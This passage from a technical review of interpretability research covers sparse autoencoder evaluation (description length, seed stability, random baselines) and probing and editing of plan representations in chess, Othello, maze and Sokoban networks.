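| All 32 original numbers | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| 8 of 512 features | 57 | 64 | 121 |
| 19 of 512 features | 114 | 152 | 266 |

With 19 active features, more than 96% of the dictionary is silent, yet the description is longer than the original and still only approximate.

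The total number of bits is the description length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose it as a better target than sparsity, and give a simple upper bound for a dictionary of *D* features with *B* bits per strength:

description length ≲ L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, but identifying an entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 2,000 bits, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Ranking by L0 alone would put this dictionary first. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance and the other two methods lose no information.

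A full accounting also includes the remaining error and the dictionary. The dictionary in the Sokoban example holds 16,384 numbers, or about 131,000 bits, which is negligible when spread over a million squares but substantial for a small dataset.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error to see what kind of features this measure favours. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits. Very wide and sparse SAEs learned features close to whole digits, much like memorised examples. An SAE of intermediate width and sparsity gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Decision concepts that a simpler model can reuse in many positions are more like these strokes than like memorised digits.

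Minimizing description length does not solve the clock problem, however. If the only requirement is 99% explained variance, the shortest description of that agent leaves out left–right. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be a change in the model's output loss instead of a squared error. For a planner, the equivalent is to limit how much the policy or return may change and find the shortest description within that limit.

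### Different seeds, different features

A compact code that preserves the policy may still be only one of many. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. With about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) measures such overlap by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one by cosine similarity. It counts a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7. It proposes weight regularisation as a remedy for low overlap.

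The problem also occurs outside large language models. *PhysSAE* (2026) finds an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features on small networks trained to solve physics equations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs can function well without reproducing the same features. This matters if a researcher plans to transfer "feature 212" to another agent, because another run might not produce that feature.

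*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) offers the best reply so far. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer and recorded how often each feature reappeared. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average recurrence rate was about 75%. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them changed explained variance and next-token predictions only slightly, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in firing frequency. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but the SAE divided that region differently.

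This suggests training several SAEs and keeping the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most stable features in a pool of runs, and after brief further training these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. For planners, this method may discard rare features that matter in critical positions, and next-token loss averaged over ordinary text can't show whether they do. Recurring features may also be wrong, since every run could combine the same two concepts into one feature if they always occur together.

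### Readable features without learned computation

A feature can look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to language models with random weights and found that several common scores often failed to distinguish these models from trained ones. One proposed explanation is that the text already has sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. Another is that random networks amplify or create such structure. In Sokoban, an SAE applied to an untrained network would probably also find a clean "wall here" feature, because the walls are in the input.

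Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. On Gemma-2-2B they compared trained SAEs with versions whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored about as well on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), on recovering labelled concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). However, a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom. When the decoder directions were frozen, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE, so learning the directions clearly contributed something.

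Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the usual metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs. The remedy is to report the same scores for random baselines. For a planner, these should include an untrained copy of the network and an SAE with random directions. A plan feature passes this test if it appears only in the trained network and changes the network's moves more than a random direction does, whereas a "wall here" feature would fail.

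A large dictionary also produces false matches by chance, since some of its thousands of features will correlate with any label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals but carry no additional information about the label. A classifier receives both, and each feature gets a score *W*, the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A useless feature should lose to its copy about as often as it wins, so the number of clear losses gives an estimate of how many of the clear wins are luck. The method picks the lowest threshold *t* for which

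(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

if the target is a false discovery rate of 10%. Enkhbayar tested 512 highly active features from the small language model Pythia-70M on whether a film review was positive, and kept 129. With 129 wins, the rule tolerates at most 11 losses of the same size.

The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar generates the copies from a Gaussian distribution, which is a doubtful fit for features that are usually exactly zero. The 383 rejected features may track something other than sentiment, so they aren't necessarily noise. The same procedure could screen Sokoban features against the label "the next push goes left", but it would only establish an association, so the selected features would still need to be tested by intervention.

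### Split and curved concepts

Pressure to reduce L0 encourages an SAE to split one concept across several features. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no concepts, A and B. An SAE can learn one feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The reconstruction is identical, but the three-feature version always has a lower L0 because it uses one feature instead of two when both concepts are present.

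Description length doesn't always favour the split. If A and B each occur 30% of the time and are independent, two features give an L0 of 0.60 and take about 1.76 bits per input, while three give an L0 of 0.51 and take 1.92 bits. If A and B still each occur 30% of the time but occur together 25% of the time, the three features take only 1.38 bits, so the split is worth making. The criterion therefore allows a "both" feature when the combination is common enough to shorten the description. It complements the Matryoshka SAE, which protects general features during training.

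Split features may also work well as a group. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when a feature fires on exactly those examples. A single ReLU feature draws one flat boundary, so it fails if other examples surround the concept. Several features that must all be active can bound the concept from different sides, but they also fail if other examples lie inside its outline, as when the concept forms a ring around them. These results concern which concepts suitable features could isolate, and training may not find those features.

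Curved concepts, such as the circle of weekdays in language models, cause a related difficulty because no single straight direction can follow a curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined such curves in Llama 3.1 8B with five kinds of SAE. All five explained more than 85% of the variance, but they spread each curve over many more features than its dimensions required. For calendar years, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues note that many such divisions of a curve are equally valid, which would also explain part of the disagreement between seeds. Strengthening a single feature may then push the activations off the curve instead of along it.

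They respond by interpreting features in groups, which they identify by checking which features fire together or exclude each other. *Structuring Sparsity* instead builds the groups into its SAEs, which switch whole blocks of directions on or off and let the strengths within an active block vary freely. In a synthetic test with known curves, these SAEs recovered 93–97% of each curve's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. On DINOv3, a typical block used two to four dimensions.

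Blocks can also shorten the description. If the 512 features in the Sokoban example formed 128 blocks of four, with two blocks active, we would still store eight strengths, but identifying the active features would take 13 bits instead of 57. Whether blocks suit a planner depends on its concepts. The four directions a box can move are separate alternatives, so single features may represent them well, while a car's steering angle and its distance from the vehicle ahead vary continuously and seem better candidates for blocks.

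## Tests on models whose correct concepts are known

An ordinary network has no list of right answers to check an SAE's features against. Synthetic activations come with such a list, but no network learned to produce them. Board games lie between these cases because a network learns the game from examples, and a short program can use the rules to work out whether a position has, say, a knight on f3. Researchers therefore pick a task whose variables a program can label, decompose the network's activations without using the labels, and count how many of the variables appear among the components.

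They usually score a match by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a feature's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases on which it fires). Suppose 100 positions have a knight on f3, and a feature fires on 40 of them and on 10 other positions. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.8, its recall is 40/100 = 0.4, and its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.53.

### Chess and Othello models

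In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with more than 500 SAEs for each of two games. Their two networks are small language models with the same design, which has eight layers and 512 numbers per token. One was trained on 20 million random but legal Othello games, the other on 16 million human chess games. Each network receives only the list of moves and predicts what comes next, so it has to infer where the pieces are. For chess, the known variables are 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Othello has 128, two per square, because a disc belongs either to the player to move or to the opponent.

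Coverage measures whether each property *g* in the list *G* has a feature of its own:

coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(feature *i*, property *g*)

A feature counts as on when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its highest recorded value. The researchers use the fraction that gives the best score.

Board reconstruction measures whether the features contain the board between them. Using 1,000 games, the researchers list every property that each feature predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they mark a property as present whenever any feature listed for it fires, and score the resulting board by F1. The best results were:

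| Components | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs reconstructed most of the board but often had no single feature for a given piece on a given square. Many features fire on a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose five features each fire on a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never elsewhere. Together they detect every such knight, so reconstruction is perfect for this property. But each feature has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, so coverage is 0.33.

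The published Othello coverage figure of 0.52 is probably too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, point out that the scoring code divides by 192 properties but never scores the 64 for empty squares, so no SAE can get above 0.667. If the 0.52 came from the same code, the average over the 128 scored properties is about 0.78.

The gap between trained and untrained networks is reassuring, because automated interpretability scores often fail to separate the two. But the gap depends on which properties the test includes. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces still on their starting squares, because the length of the game so far largely predicts those. When they included these pieces, the reconstruction score for an SAE on the first layer, which contains very little board information, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

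They also scored 14 kinds of tactical and strategic property in chess, which are closer to what a player would base a decision on. Five of them show how differently a score can come about:

| Property | Probe F1, trained network | SAE coverage, trained network | SAE coverage, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| King in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
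| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork available | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The SAE found "king in check" perfectly, but only in the trained network. It did badly on forks and pins, but the probes also did poorly on them, so the network may not represent them linearly, or at all. "Can give check" is the clearest failure of the SAE itself, because a probe could read it well but the best SAE feature did hardly better than one from an untrained network. An F1 of 0.52 is also easy to get. A feature that fires on every position scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for a property that holds in a fraction *p* of positions, which is 0.52 when *p* is 35%.

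These scores also showed differences that the usual ones missed. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on L0 and on preserving the network's predictions, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction. However, when Bussmann and colleagues used the test on the same chess network, they found no clear advantage for their Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of up to 150. They suggest that the network may be too small, since 150 active features is already a lot for a space of 512 dimensions.

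### Eight dictionaries at one level of sparsity

In November 2026, Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of dictionary on the Othello network, each with 8,192 features. At default settings, their L0 values ran from 32.5 to 1,808, too wide a range for a fair comparison. The researchers therefore averaged the L0 values of the best-scoring version of each kind, which gave about 219, and used the version of each kind closest to that average. The final eight had L0 values between 184 and 260, but their board reconstruction scores still ran from 0.464 to 0.938.

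L0 alone is therefore a poor measure of a dictionary's quality, because a dictionary can score well on sparsity and still fail to recover the right variables.

Some of the spread may come from how the comparison was set up. A kind of dictionary that does best at a much lower L0 was tested away from its best setting. Karvonen and colleagues had already trained five of the eight on raw activations, while the three new ones were trained on rescaled activations. Cao and colleagues matched only sparsity, so the low scorers may have scored low because they reconstruct the activations less well. However, Korznikov and colleagues found on synthetic data that better reconstruction does not guarantee the right features.

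An L0 of 219 is also not very sparse for a layer of 512 numbers. At 8 bits per number, recording which features are active and how strongly takes about 3,200 bits, compared with 4,096 for the original activations. This saves about 22% but only approximates the activations.

The eight dictionaries also differed on a second task, detecting illegal moves without labels. Cao and colleagues measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next and treated an unusually small shift as a sign of an illegal move. With the raw activations, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the best dictionary's codes, the figure was about 75%, but only some of the eight dictionaries improved on the raw activations.

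In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) started from the features and looked for a rule to describe each one, whereas coverage and reconstruction start from a list of properties and look for features. The network is smaller, with six layers, and predicts legal moves on a 6×6 board. Zhang fitted a decision tree to each feature, using hand-written yes-or-no facts about the game. The share of features that a tree could predict with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the last for SAEs, and from 58.1% to 1.8% for transcoders.

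Poor training is an unlikely explanation, because the network's accuracy stayed above 99% when Zhang substituted the sparse versions. The problem is partly that the list of facts had no adequate description for 13–20% of the features. So even in a game with simple rules, a researcher's list of known variables fits worst in the layers closest to the output, where researchers would most want to find decision concepts.

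### The Game of Hidden Rules

The known variables so far all describe a board, but the Game of Hidden Rules adds one that is not on the board, the hidden rule itself. The player has to clear nine coloured shapes from a 6×6 grid with a bucket at each corner, moving each shape to a bucket that the rule allows. The only feedback is whether the game accepts a move. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the game in detail and use it to study transfer between rules in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*.

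*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, uses just two rules. Both depend only on an object's shape:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules disagree about every shape, so a player who tries a move that fits one of them learns which rule is active. Before that, the player can only guess, so even a perfect player makes one mistake in half of all episodes, or about 0.056 mistakes per object.

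The agent is a transformer with six layers and 256 numbers per token. Its input contains up to eight earlier rounds (the board, the move and whether the game accepted it), followed by the current board. It outputs the two coordinates of the object to move, one after the other, and then the bucket. The researchers trained it first by imitation of successful moves from a script, and then by reinforcement learning over 10,000 episodes. They never gave it the rule that applied. They froze the weights before the analysis, so any change of behaviour within an episode must come from the history in the input.

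In the published examples, the agent starts with a move that fits rule 2 and switches if the game rejects it. In one episode under rule 1, it puts a triangle in bucket 2, the game rejects the move, and the agent then puts a triangle in bucket 3 and continues correctly. The study gives no overall rate of successful switches.

The researchers then trained an SAE on the activations at the points where the agent outputs the coordinates and the bucket. Its loss includes the action term described earlier, which rewards a code that predicts the agent's action scores. They tested the features against eight concepts, the four shapes and the four buckets that the agent can choose. For each concept *c*, they took every feature whose own precision reached a threshold τ and treated these features as a group, which fires when any member fires:

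recall = P(at least one member fires | *c* is true)

group precision = P(*c* is true | at least one member fires)

At a threshold of 0.8, on 10,000 held-out samples, the averages were:

| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

### How far the shape and bucket scores can be trusted

The bucket groups have perfect recall, but nearly half of their firings are wrong, even though every member has a precision of at least 0.8. This can happen because a group is the logical OR of its members, so correct firings that members share count only once, while their separate errors add up. Suppose four features each fire 100 times, and all four are right on the same 80 decisions but each is wrong on a different 20. The group fires correctly on 80 decisions and incorrectly on 80, so its precision is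 0.5.

If the agent uses the four buckets about equally often, a bucket group with these scores fires on roughly 49% of decisions, although only 25% belong to it. The average recall and precision give an F1 of about 0.68 for buckets and 0.75 for shapes, so shapes have the higher F1 even though buckets have the higher recall. Both are well above the 0.40 that a group would get by firing on every decision, so the features carry information about the concepts.

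A large dictionary makes high recall easier to reach. The study does not give the number of features, but one example is feature 8720, so there must be more than 8,700. The layer has 256 numbers, and the study scores eight concepts. With that many features, some will pass the threshold by luck. The definition sets no minimum number of firings, so a feature that fires once, on a decision for bucket 2, has a precision of 1 and joins the bucket 2 group. Out of 1,000 features that each fire once at random, about 250 would qualify. If the researchers chose and scored the features on the same decisions, these lucky features would raise recall. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by choosing features on one set of games and scoring them on another.

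The action term is another reason for caution. Because the bucket is part of the action, training directly rewards a code that makes the bucket easy to read, so the bucket features are partly a product of the method. Shape has lower recall, and it is not part of the agent's output because the agent picks an object by its coordinates. This is consistent with the action term favouring bucket features, but doesn't prove it. But the SAE computes its code from the agent's activations, so the term can only bring out information that they already contain. Training a second SAE without the term would show how much it contributes.

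The individual features are more interesting than the group scores. One fires at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. That move is right under rule 2 but wrong under rule 1, and it succeeds about half the time, as expected from a first guess. Feature 8720 fires when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2, as rule 1 requires. The labels "circle to bucket 1" and "square to bucket 2" fit these features nearly as well as "try rule 2" and "rule 1 confirmed". Each description is based on the 64 decisions where the feature fired most strongly, and its weaker firings may look different.

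The reported scores do not include the active rule, which is the one variable the agent has to infer. The researchers also did not change any feature to see whether the agent's move changed. They could remove a candidate "rule 1" feature after a rejection and check whether the agent returns to rule 2. The features match describable properties of the agent's choices, but without such a test they have not been shown to meet the definition of a decision concept.

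### Known variables and used variables

Karvonen and colleagues studied two sequence models, neither of which needs to plan. The Othello network learned from random legal games, where looking ahead would not improve its predictions, and the chess network learned to continue human games. Recovering the board from their activations is good evidence that an SAE can find variables a network has computed, but much weaker evidence that it would find a plan.

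The board may not be the right variable for Othello. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained Othello sequence models on many small datasets, each of which gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. A model that organises games by board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer did so 70% of the time, about as often as one with no Othello training. The models were also more likely to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained a model to output the board, its boards often had wrong discs but still had the right set of legal moves.

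Probes can read the same kind of board with 99% accuracy, so the full board is present in the activations, but the models seem to rely on a coarser distinction when they learn something new. An SAE that mainly captured this coarser distinction would score lower on coverage, even though it might describe the network better.

Solving mazes is closer to planning. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained transformers to read a list of open connections between cells and write out the path from start to finish. They trained SAEs on two of these networks, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Each connection had its own feature in one network, but had two in the other, one general and one specific. A score based on single features could miss such a pair.

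These researchers also switched features on and off. Switching on the feature for a connection that the maze lacked could make the network draw its path through that connection. Switching features off worked less well. In the network with two features per connection, switching features on succeeded in 35% of cases and switching them off never did, because the mazes used for the second test had more connections than that network could handle. So the features influence the route, but they represent the maze and not the path that the network is about to choose.

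Even an accurate set of concepts can fail to explain a model's choice. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts what a human player of a given rating would do. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting, while the share of best moves rose from 14.4% in the lowest rating band to 89.4% in the highest. A researcher therefore could not have told a blunder from a good move using the probes alone.

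Jiao and colleagues then strengthened SAE features associated with the concept that mattered in each position. In the lowest band, this raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Retraining only the final linear layer raised it to 82.8%, so strengthening the SAE features achieved about 40% of the improvement from retraining. All 172 concepts describe the current position, and the researchers leave multi-move plans for future work.

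## Reading and editing plans in Sokoban networks

The chess and Othello concepts in the previous section describe the current board. In Sokoban, two research groups looked for concepts that describe which way each box will go and which way the agent will walk. Each group trained its own network of the same design, read both concepts from the activations, and then edited the activations to change what the agent did.

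### The DRC network

A standard Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets, and the agent pushes a box by walking into it. In the version Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points for every step, earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and earns 10 for finishing the level.

The recurrent network that Guez and colleagues designed is called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is also convolutional, so it combines each square's numbers with those of its neighbours in the same way everywhere on the board. The version that both groups studied, DRC(3,3), has three such layers, each with 32 channels, and runs them three times per move, which gives nine layers of computation before each choice. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer on the next pass, and a summary of the whole board goes to every square, so information can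 travel quickly between distant squares.

After the third pass, an ordinary dense layer takes input from the whole board and produces the move probabilities and a value estimate. This final stage contains about 820,000 of the network's 1.29 million weights. After two billion training steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder "medium" set.

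### Reading a plan one square at a time

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network built like this would store its plan as labels attached to squares of the board. They tested two concepts. For boxes, a square's label is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For the agent, it is the direction in which the agent will next step onto it. Both concepts have a fifth label, "never". If a box will go left twice and then up, its current square and the next one have the label "left" and the third has "up". The labels depend on what the agent does later and can't be read off the current board, so the researchers filled them in after each episode had finished.

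Their smallest probe sees only the 32 memory values that one layer stores at one square, and has 160 weights. A larger one also sees the eight surrounding squares. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore calculated F1 separately for each of the five labels and averaged the results. These are the averages for the best layer, next to probes that saw the same squares of the raw board:

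| Concept | Squares the probe sees | F1 from activations | F1 from raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box direction | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction | 9 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The one-square baseline is very weak, since a single square of the raw board shows only whether it holds a wall, a box and so on. The nine-square rows are a better comparison, and the gap between the activations and the raw board is still large there. The small difference between one and nine squares for the activations means that the network stores the label for a square at that square instead of spreading it over the neighbourhood.

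Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a layer's activations for the entire board to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but did only a little better than probes on the raw board. So the plan resembles a set of arrows drawn on a map more than an ordered list of moves, because the arrows alone don't give the order in which the agent will follow them.

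Taufeeque and colleagues probed their own network on hard levels, using 192 numbers per square from all three layers. Their agent probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next leave a square, which Bush and colleagues had found somewhat harder to read than the direction of arrival. The box probe reached an F1 of 86.4%, and the agent probe reached 72.3%. The box probe also identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

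### How the arrows appear

Bush and colleagues watched plans form by drawing the decoded arrows after every pass. Chains of arrows, often several at a time, grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends of a problem, except that a standard program extends one chain at a time. When two chains led to the same target, one moved to another target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network planned a new route around it. When they opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the network sometimes kept the old one.

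The researchers chose these examples and drew many of the levels by hand, so the pictures can suggest an algorithm but can't show how often the network uses it. A behavioural test gives stronger evidence. In a set of corridor levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the corridor's entrance and blocks the agent from reaching another box at the far end. If the plan grows backward from the far end, the network should need more computation for the arrows to reach the entrance of a longer corridor. The researchers made the agent stand still before its first move for a few "thinking steps", each of which gives the network three more passes. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, and one, two and three steps for each successive increase in length. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later traced the growth of chains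 in both directions to the network's weights.

Thinking steps also made the decoded plans more accurate on ordinary levels. To see when this ability arose, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million training steps for the first 50 million. Checkpoints whose plans were easier to decode also solved more extra medium levels when given five thinking steps. Both measures could have risen because the network was improving at everything, so this correlation is weaker evidence than an edit to the activations.

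Taufeeque and colleagues found that the trained agent also gives itself time to think. Early in a level, it often walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward. The box probe's F1 was 51% at the start of these circles, compared with 68% at similar moments in other episodes, and the score then rose faster than usual. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent apparently tends to wait when its plan is poor.

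### Editing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues give a two-part definition of a causally represented plan. Let *z*ₜ be the network's activations now, *s*ₖ a possible later state of the game, *a*ₖ the action the agent takes there, and *m* a simple model such as a linear probe. The two conditions are:

1. Prediction: *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ), on average over later steps.
2. Causality: if someone changes *z*ₜ, the agent's later actions change so that *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) still holds.

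The second condition is demanding because, after an edit, the agent has to do what the probe now predicts, not just something different.

Bush and colleagues tested this on levels with a short route and a long one, where the unedited agent takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector at squares along the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for each concept, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection:

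| Layer edited | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size succeeded surprisingly often, and for agent routes their success rate varied widely from one vector to the next. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short route can sometimes drive the agent off it. The clearest result for boxes is in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

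Bush and colleagues also built 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking steps. They added an arrow to its activations for stepping into the corridor, for pushing the blocking box aside, or both. With suitable layers and strengths, these edits let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have lost. This result is harder to explain as disturbance, because damage to the activations would not usually make an agent play better.

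### A more exact edit, and a harder test

Adding a fixed vector raises the probe's score by the same amount everywhere, whether the score was already high or far too low. Taufeeque and colleagues instead make the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen level α. For activations *h* and a probe direction *p*,

*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖²

Suppose *p* = (2, 1) and α = 13. Activations of (1, 1) score 3, so the formula adds 2*p* and gives (5, 3), which scores 13. Activations of (0, −2) score −2, so it adds 3*p* and gives (6, 1), which also scores 13. Adding *p* once to each would give scores of 8 and 3. If the score is already above 13, the formula changes nothing. The researchers also set the scores of the competing labels to zero, so that a high score for "left" can't exceed the score for "up".

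They applied this to states from hard levels, without choosing positions that had two convenient routes. The effect is the share of edits after which the agent acted accordingly:

| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

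In the best-case column, the researchers tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. The 82.5% is therefore the share of situations in which at least one alternative worked. The success rate for one particular direction is likely to be closer to 49.3%, which implies that about one and a half of the three alternatives worked in an average situation. For the agent's own direction, the average is 0.21 successes per situation, almost the same as the share of situations with any success. So when an edit to the agent's direction worked, it nearly always worked in only one direction.

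The box direction therefore counts as a decision concept. The "next box" probe has a slightly higher F1 than the agent probe but gives hardly any control, so a high F1 does not guarantee control.

### Why reading is easier than control

Bush and colleagues redirected the agent with success rates of up to 98.8%, compared with 7.1% for Taufeeque and colleagues, but the two groups ran very different tests. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route on levels where an alternative was available. When they left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes, so much of the control over the agent's path came from closing one route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square, in positions where the agent might be pushing a box. During a push, the box plan largely determines where the agent has to walk.

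Editing one square also leaves the rest of the plan in place. If the arrow under a box now points up but the following squares still encode a chain to the right, the activations are inconsistent. The network also keeps rebuilding its plan from the board. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced a detour for four moves. The agent followed it, then took a shorter path as soon as they stopped. Edits to box directions also tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box. Such failures lower the causal score, but one would expect them from an agent that checks its plans against the board.

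Part of the gap comes from the probes. A probe can use any activation that helps it predict the plan, including those that merely accompany the plan, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the Sokoban probes put some weight on such channels. Another part may come from which layer is edited. In a variant with nine layers that run once per move, Bush and colleagues could read the box plan slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits worked much better in layer 6, perhaps because later layers hold a copy of a decision the network has already made.

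Reading plans also seems easier to research than editing them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the findings of the 2025 study and disabled web access. The teams recovered an average of 75.8% of those findings, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts. They did better on probing than on interventions or on how plans form, and they missed the bidirectional planning. The 2025 study may have been in the language models' training data, but other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6–19% of the findings, which suggests that memory alone was not enough.

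### The missing values of rejected plans

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best, and they looked for these evaluations in the network. The whole-board probes described earlier predicted the network's value estimate almost perfectly, but so did probes given only the average of the activations over all squares. That average is probably a count of the squares the agent still has to visit, which nearly determines the remaining reward but contains no information about routes the agent has considered and dropped. Probes on single squares showed no pattern that looked like separate values for separate plans. The thinking time the network needed for a level also did not track the amount of work the level takes A*, a classical search program. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does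 not search in this sense.

Bush and colleagues read the redrawn arrows as evidence of evaluation. The two views are compatible if the network repairs a plan where the plan runs into a wall or another chain, without scoring the whole plan. The value probes may also have had the wrong target, since they tested for expected reward and the network could choose between routes using some other quantity. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* supports this possibility by describing competing routes that suppress each other until only the more strongly active one remains.

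### Networks without memory, and another game

A network can form a readable plan without recurrence or repeated passes. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a feed-forward convolutional network with 3.07 million weights and no memory between moves. A box-direction probe on all its layers reached an F1 of 84.5%, close to the DRC's score. But the ResNet must plan afresh on every move, so its plan did not improve during the episode, and it solved fewer of the harder levels than the DRC. A similar F1 doesn't imply equally good plans, because a probe's predictions count as correct whenever they match what the agent does, even if the agent fails the level.

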